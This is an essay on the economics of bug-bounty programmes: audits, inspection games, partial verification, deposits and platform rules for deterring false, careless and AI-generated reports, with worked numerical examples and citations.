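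An organiser's best policy can also allow some false claims. Das and colleagues simulate three types of people with payments of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3, where an audit costs 0.7 and a false claim is worth nothing to the organiser. When most people belong to the top type, the organiser does best to let everyone claim the top payment. To stop the lowest type from claiming it, the organiser would have to audit 71 per cent of top claims, nearly all of them honest, at an average cost of 0.5 per claim. Each lie by the lowest type costs the organiser 1.5, made up of 1.0 in overpayment and 0.5 in lost value. If hardly anyone is of the middle type, tolerating these lies is cheaper than auditing when fewer than a quarter of people are of the lowest type.

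In these simulations, the policy that is best for the organiser allows less lying than the policy that is best for all parties combined, because an overpayment costs the organiser money but is only a transfer between the parties.

A fixed budget brings a further danger. The more people make the highest claim, the more thinly the organiser has to spread its audits, and the safer that claim becomes. If n people make claims, Das and colleagues show that everyone claiming the highest payment is a stable outcome under any policy when the organiser can afford no more than

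n × (top payment − next payment) / (amount a caught liar has to pay)

audits. Suppose a bounty receives 100 reports, of which 20 deserve $10,000 and the rest $5,000. A reporter caught exaggerating gets nothing and pays $2,500, which amounts to paying $12,500 after receiving the larger reward. If everybody is honest, auditing 40 per cent of the 20 top claims is enough to keep them honest, and that takes eight audits. But if all 100 reporters claim the top grade, eight audits give each of them only an 8 per cent chance of being caught. To rule that outcome out, the organiser needs the capacity for more than 40 audits.

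With more than 40, the organiser can announce that its audit rates will depend on the reports it receives. It audits at moderate rates if the mix of claims looks normal, and spends its whole budget on the top claims if there are too many of them. Das and colleagues give an efficient way to compute the best such policy, under a condition on how fast penalties rise with payments. But the organiser has to know what a normal mix looks like, because a sudden run of critical reports could come from mass exaggeration or from the release of a better tool for finding flaws.

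Das and colleagues also prove that a higher penalty never leaves the organiser worse off, but they assume that audits never make mistakes and leave imperfect audits to future work.

### An organiser that makes no promises

All these policies require the organiser to carry out the audits it has announced. *Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs* (Jalota, Tsao and Pavone, 2026) drops that requirement. In its model, an administrator hands out credits, such as food vouchers or transit passes, according to what people report about themselves. The administrator audits a claim only if the audit is worth the money at that moment, and people anticipate this when they choose how often to lie.

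Write A for the cost of an audit, F for the fine and G for the largest overpayment that a lie can bring. If a share x of the highest claims are lies worth G, an audit brings in x(F + G) on average, so the administrator audits only when x is above A/(F + G). People can lie up to that share without provoking an audit. In the equilibria that are worst for the administrator, they do exactly that, and no audits take place. The average overpayment per person can never exceed

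AG/(F + G)

in any equilibrium of this kind. Fraud persists, but the threat of an audit keeps it limited.

In a bounty with a $10,000 reward, a $2,500 deposit and a perfect check that costs $300, the organiser would start checking once more than 2.4 per cent of reports were false. Until then, fraud could cost it up to $240 per report on average. If the penalty were a loss of reputation instead of the deposit, the organiser would gain nothing from it, and these limits would rise to 3 per cent and $300. These figures come from applying the marginal rule after the reports have arrived. An organiser that could credibly promise to check would lose less. The rule also requires the organiser to know what share of reports are false, which it can normally learn only by checking some.

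Jalota and colleagues test their scheme on a transit programme for federal employees in Washington, D.C. In 2006, 4,000 employees claimed $4 million, and government investigators found that about $1 million of this, or $83,333 a month, was potentially fraudulent. The model uses monthly commuting costs of $50 and $105, a $300 fine, and audits that cost $25, $75 or $125. The $105 was the programme's real maximum, while the $50 is an illustrative guess.

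If each audit costs $75, overpayments are at most $11.62 per person a month, or about $46,500 for all 4,000 people. If the two commuting costs are equally common, the formulas imply that 27 per cent of the people with low costs would lie, which would cost about $29,500 a month. If nobody could audit and everyone acted purely for gain, all the people with low costs would lie, which would cost $110,000 a month. In every case that Jalota and colleagues plot, overpayments and the audit budget total less than the $83,333 of suspected fraud. That comparison slightly understates the scheme's cost, because the budget includes the money needed to make the threat of audits credible but not the cost of setting up an audit office.

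When there are two types of people, the audit budget and the overpayments together provably never cost more than having no auditor. With more types, the same holds if the fine is large enough. But if enough people make false claims regardless of incentives, auditing becomes worthwhile and the equilibrium without audits no longer holds.

The budget can be surprisingly small. If people act separately, the administrator needs only AG/(F + G), which is $11.62 in the transit example, whether the program serves one person or 4,000. That pays for a 15 per cent chance of one audit, which is enough to deter any single person from lying more than the others. If people collude in groups, the budget has to grow with the size of the largest group, as Jalota and colleagues prove for two types. For groups of 150, it is still below $2,000.

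Das and colleagues, by contrast, need a budget that grows with the number of claims. The budgets differ because the two papers assume different kinds of cheating. Jalota and colleagues consider one person or group changing its behaviour while everyone else behaves as before, so the administrator can direct its whole budget at that person or group. Das and colleagues allow everyone to start lying at once. An open bounty is closer to the second case, because one person can run many accounts, and thousands of strangers can use the same AI tool to write similar false reports in the same week.

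## Can the best scheme be one in which some reporters lie?

An organiser that lets 4 per cent of false reports through would still prefer to receive none, but it tolerates them because stopping them would cost more than letting them through. Some economists make the stronger claim that the organiser should deliberately choose rules under which some people lie, because those rules work better than any under which nobody lies. Another of their claims is that some people will lie under any rules the organiser can be trusted to follow.

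The revelation principle seems to rule out the first of these. It is the theorem that, under stated conditions, any outcome a scheme can reach can also be reached by one in which everyone reports truthfully. If people lie under a scheme, its designer can work out what each kind of person gets by lying, then rewrite the rules so that they get the same by telling the truth. Nobody gains by lying under the new rules, because a lie can only bring a result that the person could have had under the old rules and didn't choose.

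In the earlier example without a penalty, someone who fakes a report has a 4 per cent chance of $10,000, worth $400 on average. The organiser could instead offer $400 to anyone who admits to having found nothing. Fakers would earn just as much on average by admitting it, and the organiser would save the $644 it spends on checking each fake. Nobody would lie, and the organiser's cost per valid report would fall from $1,688 to $1,044.

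No organiser would do this, because people who would never have faked a report would ask for the $400 too. Faking would have taken some effort or troubled their conscience, but admitting they found nothing would do neither. The revelation principle in its basic form assumes that lying takes no effort and troubles no one's conscience, that anyone can make any claim, and that the organiser keeps its promises. Each of these assumptions can fail in a bounty.

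### When people can exaggerate only a little

Suppose an organiser wants to pay for jailbreaks that work at least half the time. It has no time to run the attacks, so it asks reporters for a log of 20 attempts. Three reporters have attacks that work 30, 50 and 70 per cent of the time. Attempts take little effort, so each reporter can make a hundred logs and send only the best one.

An attack that works 30 per cent of the time produces at least 10 successes in about one log in 21. One that works 50 per cent of the time produces at least 14 in about one log in 17. The reporter of either attack can therefore almost always pass for the reporter of the next stronger one. But the 30 per cent attack produces at least 14 successes in only about one log in 3,800, so its reporter can't pass for the one with the best attack.

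If the organiser asks for 10 successes, it will pay for the 30 per cent attack. If it asks for 14, it will almost always pay for the two attacks it wants and reject the 30 per cent attack. But the reporter with the 50 per cent attack gets paid by sending a misleading log. If that reporter honestly sent the first log, the log would have only a 6 per cent chance of meeting the requirement. Lowering the requirement to suit honest reporters would mean paying for the 30 per cent attack again.

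Green and Laffont (1986) identified this problem in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*. In their model, what people can say depends on what is true of them. The revelation principle holds under their nested range condition, which requires that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can also pass for C. The three reporters break this condition. The three types in Green and Laffont's own example, which Strausz (2017) sets out with payoffs in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, also break it. All three types prefer the same one of two outcomes, but the principal wants to give it only to the second and third, and can do so only by relying on the second to pose as the third.

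Payments can sometimes keep reporters honest. In *Mechanism Design*, Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues give an example with the same structure, where the principal can keep everyone honest by paying the lowest type as much as it would gain by lying. A scheme that relies on lying achieves the same result without paying anybody. In a bounty, the prize is itself money, so the honest scheme would mean paying the full reward for the 30 per cent attack, which defeats the purpose. Caragiannis and colleagues also show that if every lie has some chance of being caught, large enough payments can keep reporters honest whatever result the principal wants. The reporters in the bounty example have no chance of being caught, because every log they send is genuine.

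A scheme that relies on lies can also be hard to find. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021) prove in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* that finding the best scheme is NP-hard when the revelation principle fails, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This is true even if there are only two outcomes, such as paying and not paying, and everyone prefers the same one. Each kind of evidence the organiser accepts lets in everyone who can produce it, so the organiser has to judge combinations of evidence, and 30 kinds give over a billion combinations. When the revelation principle holds and everyone has the same preferences, Zhang and colleagues give a fast method for finding the best scheme that doesn't randomise. The difficulty hardly matters for a bounty with four severity grades, because someone could check all 16 combinations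 by hand.

Nobody needs to lie if the organiser asks for the claim and the evidence separately. In Green and Laffont's model, a single message serves as both. Strausz lets people say what is true of them and then tells each type which evidence to present. In the jailbreak example, the organiser could announce that anyone whose attack works half the time should say so, make a hundred logs and send the best, which must show at least 14 successes. The reporter with the 50 per cent attack would send the same log as before and get the same reward, without deceiving anyone.

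*Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) proves a similar result for imperfect tests. In its model, the agent makes a claim and the principal then chooses a test. The agent's chance of passing depends on the truth, and the agent can also fail on purpose. If the principal can commit to its rules and communicate freely with the agent, any outcome it can achieve is also possible when agents tell the truth and try their best on every test. Errors in the test are therefore not enough to make lying useful to the principal.

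A bounty meets most of these conditions, since the organiser writes the rules and can choose a test after reading the claim. The organiser may not be able to make people hand over particular evidence, but Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023) show in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* that this doesn't change what the organiser can achieve without randomising, as long as some outcome is the worst for everybody. Rejection with the full penalty is such an outcome in a bounty. The main difference from Ball and Kattwinkel's setting is that trying to pass their tests takes no time or money, whereas reporters have to spend both on proof.

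If a lie would help the scheme, the organiser can therefore usually get the same benefit by giving reporters an instruction instead. Many organisers may instead quietly raise the published threshold because they expect reporters to pick their best runs. This has much the same effect on reporters who pick their best runs, but it rejects those who take the rules literally and send an ordinary log.

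### When the organiser cannot promise to check

The schemes in which nobody lies depend on the organiser's promise to check reports even though it expects them all to be true. Suppose the organiser makes no such promise and checks only when that saves money. A check costs $200 and is always accurate, the reward is $10,000, and anyone caught faking a report loses $2,500, which goes to a third party such as a charity. Faking a report costs nothing, and many people are willing to do it if it pays.

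Checking every report would deter all fakes, so the checks would waste money, but fakes would return if the checks stopped. The situation is stable only when neither the scheme nor the reporters can gain by changing their behaviour.

With this reward and penalty, a faker breaks even when the organiser checks 80 per cent of reports, as worked out earlier. A check costs 200 and saves 10,000 if the report is false, so the organiser breaks even on checking when 2 per cent of reports are false. A fifth of those false reports go unchecked, so 0.4 per cent of all reports are frauds that the organiser pays for.

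Of 1,000 reports, 20 are false, and the organiser catches 16 of them and pays for the other four. It spends $160,000 on checks and loses $40,000 to fraud, a total of $200,000. If it could commit to checking slightly more than 80 per cent of reports, only the 980 valid ones would arrive, and checking them would cost about $157,000. The organiser loses about $43,000 because reporters don't trust it to keep checking.

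Economists call this an inspection game. If the penalty rises to $90,000, the organiser needs to check only 10 per cent of reports to make faking unprofitable. But the share of false reports stays at 2 per cent, because it depends only on the cost of the check and the size of the reward. Nine-tenths of the false reports now go unchecked, so paid frauds rise from 0.4 to 1.8 per cent of all reports. The organiser's total cost is still $200 per report, because it saves on checks exactly what it loses to the additional fraud. Cheaper checks would help much more, since a $20 check would reduce the share of false reports to 0.2 per cent.

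The organiser would also benefit from keeping the penalty. If the $2,500 were a deposit, catching a fake would be worth $12,500 to the organiser, and the share of false reports would fall to 1.6 per cent. Jalota and colleagues' formula gives the same limit, though in their worst equilibria the threat of an audit is enough. In a bounty with many anonymous reporters, however, the organiser has to carry out the checks, because one more fake doesn't noticeably change how often it checks.

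Picard studied this problem in insurance in 1996. In his model, some policyholders are honest and others will invent a claim if it pays, and the insurer can't tell them apart. If insurers can't commit to auditing, honest customers are worse off, and the loss can be large enough to close the market. Picard proposes that insurers fund a common agency to take over the cost of audits. A bounty platform that charged a flat fee for triage could do the same. If the platform bore all but $10 of the $200 cost of a check, the organiser would want to check until only 0.1 per cent of reports were false.

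The platform's own staff would then need a reason to check. In *It Takes Two*, Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) analyse this problem for blockchains, where strangers may be paid to verify one another's computations. They prove a theorem about what other researchers had named the Verifier's Dilemma. It has three conditions:

- the verifier can answer only "success" or "fail"
- an honest piece of work always passes an honest check
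- checking has a cost.

Under these conditions, no system of payments has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium in which both the person submitting the work and everyone verifying it are honest. In a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, nobody randomises and nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour.

Suppose there were an equilibrium in which all submitted work was honest and verifiers checked it. Every check would end in "success", so a verifier could answer "success" without checking, receive the same payment and save the cost of the check. The verifier would gain by doing this, so the situation could not be an equilibrium.

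Paying the verifier a bonus for each fraud caught does not solve the problem. If 2 per cent of reports are false and a check costs $200, the bonus has to be $10,000 to cover the cost of checking. At 0.1 per cent it has to be $200,000, and with no fraud, no bonus is large enough. The theorem allows for equilibria in which people randomise, as in the inspection game, where a little fraud remains. Zhao and colleagues get round the theorem by breaking its second condition with planted test cases, which give an honest verifier something to find even when nobody is cheating.

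A bounty for AI models may break the second condition without planted cases. A valid jailbreak that works half the time will often fail when a triager tries it, so two triagers who each run it will sometimes reach different verdicts from a colleague who approves everything. Zhao and colleagues note that this kind of uncertainty in machine learning can replace planted cases. The organiser can also break the first condition by asking triagers for the model's answers from new runs instead of a simple verdict. Triagers could invent those answers too, but that takes more effort than inventing a verdict.

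Invalid reports that aren't fraudulent have a larger effect. In the inspection game, the organiser checks everything once more than 2 per cent of reports are false. If honest mistakes and careless reports already exceed that share, the organiser will check every report even without having promised to, and deliberate fakes won't be profitable. The share of false reports was far above 2 per cent both in the reports that Zheng and colleagues collected and in those that curl received.

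The inspection game therefore describes ordinary triage poorly. It applies much better to checks that only fraud makes necessary, such as finding out whether the person who reported a bug also planted it. Planting a bug is always deliberate, so an organiser that has seen no such fraud for a year has little reason to keep looking. Some planted bugs probably go undetected in real programmes for this reason.

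### When lying costs money

Reporters can often make a finding look more severe by spending more on it. Suppose each finding has a true severity score between 0 and 100, and each point of apparent severity above the true score costs the reporter $500 in misleading evidence. The organiser sees only the apparent score, but wants to pay $10,000 for findings with a true score of at least 50 and nothing for the rest.

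If the organiser sets the bar at 50, anyone with a true score above 30 can profit by exaggerating. If it sets the bar at 70, exaggerating is worthwhile only for people with a true score of at least 50, since anyone lower would have to spend more than $10,000. The organiser then pays exactly the people it wants to pay, because everyone with a true score between 50 and 70 lies.

To stop people exaggerating, the organiser has to raise the payment gradually. It could pay nothing for a score of 40 and $500 more for each additional point, reaching $10,000 at 60. Exaggerating by one more point would then cost a reporter as much as it brought in. But the organiser would pay something for findings that don't deserve a reward and less than the full reward for some that do.

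Suppose 100 reporters have true scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the organiser pays out $500,000 under either scheme. With the bar at 70, all of the money goes to the right people, but the 20 reporters with scores between 50 and 70 spend $100,000 in total on misleading evidence. With the gradual scale, nobody spends money on misleading evidence, but about $25,000 goes to findings below 50, and those between 50 and 60 receive about $25,000 less than their full rewards. An organiser that cares only about paying for the right findings should choose the high bar. If it also counts what reporters spend, it may well prefer the gradual scale.

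Lacker and Weinberg found a comparable trade-off in 1989 for contracts in which people share risk and can falsify their results at a cost. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024) reports that Lacker and Weinberg worked out the best contracts that prevent falsification, then showed that contracts which allow it can do better. It also describes Crocker and Morgan's 1998 model, in which a contract sets both a payment and what the person should present for each true state. The cost of falsification can depend on how far what they present is from the truth, and the best contract includes some falsification.

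Perez-Richet and Skreta treat submitting a score, which may cost money, as an action separate from what people say about themselves. This restores a version of the revelation principle, in which people tell the organiser the truth and follow its instructions. But the organiser may instruct them to submit a falsified score, and it then receives false evidence even though everyone is honest in what they say.

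*Test Design Under Falsification*, an earlier paper by Skreta and Perez-Richet, compares two kinds of test when a decision-maker must accept or reject someone who can secretly falsify the test's input. If there are enough possible states of the world, the best test for the decision-maker involves falsification, which may be a heavy burden on the person tested. A test immune to falsification leaves that person better off, just as reporters with scores between 40 and 70 do better under the gradual scale in the bounty example. Neither kind of test is fully efficient.

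Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Fraud-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, study goods that are allocated without payment. They look for the best rules among those that are immune to gaming, so their optimum excludes falsification by assumption. They conclude that such rules make a system fairer and more trusted but lose some efficiency in who gets what. The paper therefore doesn't show that honesty always produces the best allocation, but it does support honest rules on the grounds that people also care about fairness and trust.

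The case for allowing falsification is weak for most bounties, because people have to search before they have a finding to exaggerate. Suppose the reporter from earlier, who spends $8,500 on each finding, expects a score of 60. The gradual scale pays them $10,000, leaving a profit of $1,500. With the bar at 70, they would have to spend another $5,000 on misleading evidence and would lose $3,500, so they wouldn't search at all. The high bar pays the right people among those who report, but it discourages valid reports.

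It also gives the organiser less information. Findings with true scores between 50 and 70 are all reported as 70, so engineers can't tell which of them to fix first.

Finally, the high bar works only if exaggerating is harder for people with worse findings. Jailbreak logs meet this condition, because making a 30 per cent attack look like a 70 per cent one takes over 200 times as many attempts as starting from a 50 per cent attack. Written explanations probably don't, because AI tools can make them convincing with little effort, however minor the flaw.

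## How should careless and false reports be charged for?

Careless reporters often submit findings without checking them because they would earn nothing for the time spent checking. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models this choice and the rules that platforms were then introducing to reduce invalid reports.

Reporters in the model divide their time between searching for flaws and checking what they have found. A fixed share q of their finds is real. They drop any find that checking shows to be false and send the rest. Someone who makes x finds and checks y of them therefore sends qx valid reports and (1 − q)(x − y) invalid ones. The organiser pays R for each valid report, so the reporter earns qxR however many finds they check. Checking takes time and brings in no money, so a reporter who faces no penalty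 for invalid reports checks nothing, even if checking is quick.

Laszka and colleagues work through an example in arbitrary units. A valid report is worth 10 to the organiser, triage costs 1 per report, a unit of the reporter's time costs 1, and a fifth of all finds are real. Searching for time t produces ln(10t + 1) finds, and checking for time v determines the validity of ln(20v + 1) of them, so both have diminishing returns and checking is faster. With no rule against invalid reports, the organiser's best reward is 2.07, and it receives four invalid reports for every valid one. The formulas imply that triaging the invalid reports costs the organiser 1.14, more than the 0.83 it has left after all costs.

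The paper compares three remedies:

- an accuracy threshold, which lets people report only while a minimum share of their reports is valid
- a rate cap, which limits how many reports each person can send in a given period
- a charge for each invalid report, which the paper calls a "validation reward" because the organiser could equally lower the reward and pay a bonus for accuracy.

The table shows how much each remedy raises the organiser's net benefit. When there is only one type of reporter, the reward stays at 2.07. The loss of valid reports follows from the model's formulas at the settings shown.

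| Remedy | Setting with one type | Gain with one type | Valid reports lost with one type | Gain with two types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 74% valid | 70% | 24% | 31% |
| Rate cap | 0.2 reports | 55% | 34% | 13% |
| Charge per invalid report | 0.17 or more | 69% | 29% | 52% |

The organiser loses valid reports under every remedy because reporters spend extra time checking each find and so search less. It still gains overall because at least 93 per cent of the invalid reports disappear. A charge of 0.17, about a twelfth of the reward, is enough to make reporters check everything they find, and nobody ever pays it.

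The rate cap is the hardest to set. A cap of 0.2 reports limits even a skilled reporter to 0.2 valid ones, so a cap that is too tight wastes their ability. If it is too loose, reporters go back to sending unchecked finds. A badly set cap can easily leave the organiser worse off than having no rule.

The second type of reporter is just as good at finding possible flaws but takes eight times as long to check them. At the original reward, a 74 per cent threshold would make these reporters give up altogether. The organiser would have to lower the threshold or raise the reward for everybody, and either is expensive. A charge lets each reporter stop checking when the extra time outweighs the charges it would avoid. In the model, the organiser does best with a reward of about 4.1 and a charge of about 0.6. The quick checkers then check everything, while the slow ones check roughly one find in eight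 and pay the charge when an unchecked one proves invalid. Their payments cover part of the triage cost, and the organiser still receives the real flaws they find.

These percentages come from one set of invented numbers, though Laszka and colleagues report that other reasonable values gave a similar pattern. In practice, HackerOne found that 54 per cent of submissions were invalid before it began tackling the problem in 2015. It later said that accuracy thresholds and rate caps had together reduced the share to about 25 per cent. This before-and-after comparison is the company's own, and it doesn't show how many valid reports the rules prevented.

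A more important limit is that triage in the model costs money but never makes a mistake, so the organiser pays for every valid report and for no invalid one. Undetected fraud can't happen, and the whole gain from charging comes from having fewer reports to read. The model therefore supports charging people for careless reports, but it can't be used to estimate how much fraud a charge would stop if triage sometimes missed it.

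### What a deposit screens out

An organiser can deduct a charge from a reporter's earnings only if the reporter has earned something. A deposit collects the same charge in advance. The reporter stakes an amount D with each report, gets it back if the report is valid and forfeits it otherwise.

Suppose triage is accurate and the reporter has already found something. Sending it wins R with probability q and loses D with probability 1 − q, so it is worth sending when qR is at least (1 − q)D. That means

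q ≥ D/(R + D)

A $100 deposit on a $10,000 reward deters only people who think their report has less than about a 1 per cent chance of being valid. The same deposit is a much stronger deterrent when the reward is small. If the reward is $500, it deters anyone who is less than 17 per cent sure.

The 1 per cent figure depends on accurate triage, because a $100 penalty deters invented reports only if the organiser catches 99 per cent of them. It also depends on how often the organiser keeps the deposit. If only one invalid report in ten forfeits it, the average charge for an invalid report is $10, and the cutoff falls to 0.1 per cent.

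The right cutoff depends on which reports are worth checking. A report with probability q of being valid is worth qV on average and costs C to check, so it deserves a check when q is at least C/V. This treats rewards and deposits as transfers. The deposit that admits exactly the reports worth checking makes D/(R + D) equal to C/V, which gives

D = RC/(V − C)

If a valid report is worth $50,000, a check costs $500 and the reward is $10,000, the deposit should be about $101. If a check costs $2,000, as it might for a jailbreak that takes many runs to confirm, the deposit rises to $417. If only one in ten invalid reports forfeits the deposit, the deposit has to be ten times as large, or $1,010 in the first case.

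An organiser concerned only with its own finances would set the deposit above $101. A slightly higher deposit would deter only reports that were barely worth checking, and the organiser would collect more from each invalid report it still received.

A deposit also gives people a reason to check their finds before sending them, but the best amount for this purpose is different. If a find has a 5 per cent chance of being real, checking it first saves the reporter a $101 deposit 95 per cent of the time, so they will spend up to $96 worth of time on the check. The same check saves the organiser an average of $475 in triage. A check that takes $200 worth of the reporter's time would therefore be worth doing, but the $101 deposit is too small to make them do it.

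A $500 deposit would make the reporter's saving equal to the organiser's. It would also raise the cutoff to 4.8 per cent, which would deter many reports that are worth checking but that the reporters can't check themselves, perhaps because they lack access to the system behind the product. A single deposit achieves both aims only if the reward is V − C, the whole value of the flaw after triage. No organiser would pay that much, because it would gain nothing from the scheme.

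### Forfeits, caps and track records

Several platforms that specialise in blockchain software now have rules of this kind. Some bounties on Cantina require a deposit, and Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* uses $10 and $100 as examples. Reporters get their money back if the report is valid, or if it is legitimate but Cantina rejects it, for instance because it is out of scope. They lose it for spam, "low-effort" or AI-generated reports, and greatly exaggerating a flaw's severity.

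Cantina therefore charges for carelessness and exaggeration but not for honest mistakes. That is fairer than keeping the deposit for every invalid report, but it has two drawbacks. The cutoff falls, as in the one-in-ten example, and somebody has to judge how hard the reporter tried without being able to see it. Cantina lists "rejected" and "spam" as separate outcomes and lets reporters dispute a decision. Its rule on AI is also unclear, because a valid AI-generated report would qualify for both a refund and forfeiture of the deposit.

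The penalty for exaggeration looks weak at these amounts. If a reporter could gain $5,000 by inflating the severity and would lose $100 if caught, they would profit on average unless the chance of being caught was above about 98 per cent.

Sherlock used to charge researchers a penalty for submitting invalid issues in its audit contests, where many researchers examined the same code for a fixed period. They paid the penalty in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. In 2023, Sherlock's *Meeting the Payout Criteria* replaced the penalty with two conditions. Researchers had to have submitted at least two valid issues, and at least 20 per cent of all their issues had to be valid. Sherlock withheld earnings from anyone who fell short until they met both conditions, then paid in full.

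The withheld money works like a deposit that the reporter doesn't have to pay in advance, but its size has little to do with the harm done. An invalid issue costs nothing to a reporter whose share of valid issues is well above 20 per cent, while a reporter at the threshold can have all their new earnings frozen by one more. The threshold is also lenient, since it allows four invalid issues for each valid one. It would change nobody's behaviour in the 2016 model, where a fifth of unchecked finds are real, but would have much more effect where only one report in twenty is valid, as at curl.

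Sherlock now lists these contests as deprecated and has replaced them with a service called Audit Engine. Sherlock's live bounties do involve deposits. Under its *Platform Rules*, a reporter gets no reward and loses the deposit if the bug is publicly known or appeared in an earlier audit. The flaw in such a report is real, so the reporter is paying for not having checked earlier audits.

Node.js, the open-source project that runs JavaScript on servers, screens reporters by their records elsewhere. Its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) explains that poor reports over the winter holidays exceeded what the security team could handle. The project now accepts HackerOne reports only from people whose Signal, the average number of reputation points they earn per report, is at least 1.0. On HackerOne's points scale, that requires one resolved flaw for every "not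 applicable" report, or nearly two for every spam report.

Reporters seem to value reputation mainly because it gets them access to paid work. In a survey of 159 bug hunters, Akgul and colleagues found that gaining reputation was one of their least important motives, well behind money and learning. Losing reputation points is therefore probably a weak deterrent unless it affects what someone can submit or earn.

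Track-record rules barely affect people with good records, but the organiser has to decide what to do about people with no record. Node.js at first still let them submit through HackerOne, but since 19 February 2026 they have had to contact the project's security team on Slack, a messaging service, instead. This makes it harder for a newcomer to send fifty careless reports, but a newcomer who has found one serious flaw has to go through the same extra step.

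According to Oyama and colleagues, Immunefi limits new researchers to one report every 24 hours until one of their reports earns a payment. An honest newcomer will rarely find two flaws in a day, and if they do, the main risk is that somebody else reports the second one first. Someone using an AI tool to write a hundred reports a day can submit only one of them. They could get round the cap by opening a hundred accounts, so Immunefi bans every account belonging to anyone it finds doing this. Sherlock's requirement of two valid issues had the same purpose, because an account that got lucky once would still not have been paid.

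Code4rena, which runs audit competitions, limits how many submissions each researcher can make, based on a score for their record (*Submission limits*). Researchers with a low score or none have the lowest limits. A score of at least 0.4 removes the limit for researchers who are also certified and have supplied their tax details (*SR Wardens*). Newcomers can ask for an exemption if they rank in the top 50 at Sherlock, Cantina or Immunefi, so a good record on one platform has some value on another.

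For most competitions on Ethereum-style code, Code4rena's *Submission guidelines* require a working proof of concept with every high- or medium-risk finding, except from researchers with a score of at least 0.4. Zumer and colleagues found that demanding more evidence also makes more work for honest people. The exemption reduces this problem by sparing researchers whose reports Code4rena has more reason to trust, but honest newcomers still have to do the extra work.

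Of these rules, only a deposit puts a price on an unknown account's first report. If the deposit were $100 per report, someone filing one report from each of 100 new accounts would have to put down $10,000. Under a daily cap, they would only have to open the accounts and risk a ban.

### The argument over deposits

Bram Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, argues for charging everybody in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*. His company has spent a lot of engineering time on bad reports, including some that the bounty platform couldn't judge and had to forward. He doesn't object to people using AI to find bugs, and he assumes that many of the bad reports come from people who have worked hard on their tools and sometimes find real bugs.

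His explanation is that a wrong report now burdens only the organiser. Reports with a 1 per cent chance of being right used to be rare, because thinking up and describing a possible attack took far more work than checking it. Answering follow-up questions also took the reporter effort. A 1 per cent chance of $10,000 is worth $100, so nobody would spend $200 worth of time writing the report. If an AI tool can write it for $5, sending it makes sense. A $100 deposit, lost 99 times out of 100, turns the average profit of $95 into an average loss of $4.

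Cohen suggests a deposit of about $100 for every report, with generous refunds for submissions that are "at all earnest" even if they are mistaken. The amount fits the formula above well, but the refunds undo much of its effect. If the people sending long shots have built their own tools and believe they might be right, many of them are earnest. Refunding them gives them no reason to stop, but keeping their deposits means charging for honest mistakes, which Cohen wants to avoid. The proposal works best against people who send whatever a chatbot gives them, and Cohen may be underestimating how many such people there are.

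If people argue too much about who was earnest, his fallback is that the organiser could charge a fee and return it only at its own discretion. A $100 fee with no refunds produces almost the same cutoff as a $100 deposit, since a report is worth sending when its chance of being valid multiplied by the reward exceeds $100, but people with valid reports pay the fee too. In 2002, Schechter similarly proposed that testers pay the cost of processing their reports. With triage at $500 and a reward of $10,000, that would deter anyone less than 5 per cent sure that their report was valid, which is five times the cutoff at which reports become worth checking. Laszka and colleagues said in 2016 that nobody used the idea because it would keep too many people away.

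A deposit would most obviously keep away researchers with little money. Someone who is 50 per cent sure of a flaw worth $10,000 has an excellent bet, but can't take it without $100 to spare. Ten reports waiting for triage tie up $1,000, possibly for months. As Oyama and colleagues point out, a deposit is also harder on people without conventional banking, and Cantina's deposits go through the payment company Stripe.

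These people may be just as likely as anyone else to have a valid report. On the earlier figures, losing one valid report costs $49,500 after triage, as much as checking 99 invalid ones, so the deposit is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 99 invalid reports for every valid one it drives away. The unreported flaw also stays open to any attacker who finds it.

A reader commenting on Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* suggests charging only new users without a reputation. That would spare established researchers, but newcomers can probably least afford the charge. It might be better to let them choose between paying a deposit and using a slower route, such as Immunefi's limit of one report a day. Newcomers who are confident in their reports but can't afford the deposit could then wait, while someone with ten finds could pay to submit them all at once.

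A deposit adds little to the money honest reporters lose when triage wrongly rejects their reports. If triage rejects 10 per cent of valid reports and keeps the $100 deposit each time, an honest reporter with a real flaw loses an average of $10 in deposit and $1,000 in reward. They would lose the $1,000 even without a deposit. These mistakes raise the minimum chance of being valid that makes a report worth sending only from 0.99 to 1.1 per cent. But keeping somebody's $100 and calling their report spam is likely to make disputes over grading more bitter.

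A deposit also increases what the organiser gains by rejecting reports. The organiser can already save $10,000 by wrongly rejecting a valid report, and keeping a $100 deposit adds only 1 per cent to that gain. The deposit makes a bigger difference for honest mistakes, because labelling one as spam now earns the organiser $100 instead of nothing. A genuine programme that spends $500 on each check still loses $400 on an invalid report, so it has no reason to want more of them, but a programme that rejects reports without reading them makes $100 on each.

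Cohen admits that scammers could exploit this by setting up bounties for fake projects full of security holes, keeping the money and paying no rewards. A thousand reports would bring in $100,000. He says there are ways to reduce the problem but doesn't explain them.

One of his readers suggests giving forfeited deposits to charity. The reporter would lose just as much, and the organiser would have no reason to invent forfeits. In the earlier inspection game, an organiser that kept the penalty had more reason to check reports, but with $100 deposits and checks that cost $200, keeping the deposit would lower the share of false reports only from 2 per cent to 1.98 per cent. A fake project could still pretend to donate the money, so the platform would have to hold the deposits itself.

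The platform could also decide who forfeits. Sherlock earns a fee equal to 10 per cent of what the project pays the researcher, so it would lose $1,000 by rejecting a valid report worth $10,000. Sherlock acknowledges that this could bias its judge, since it makes money only if a bug gets a reward. The bias would favour reporters, which might offset the project's interest in rejecting reports. But the platform also has a reason to favour projects, since they are its paying customers and can take their business elsewhere. Sherlock also forbids projects from dismissing a report as known or a duplicate without clear evidence that the flaw was already public.

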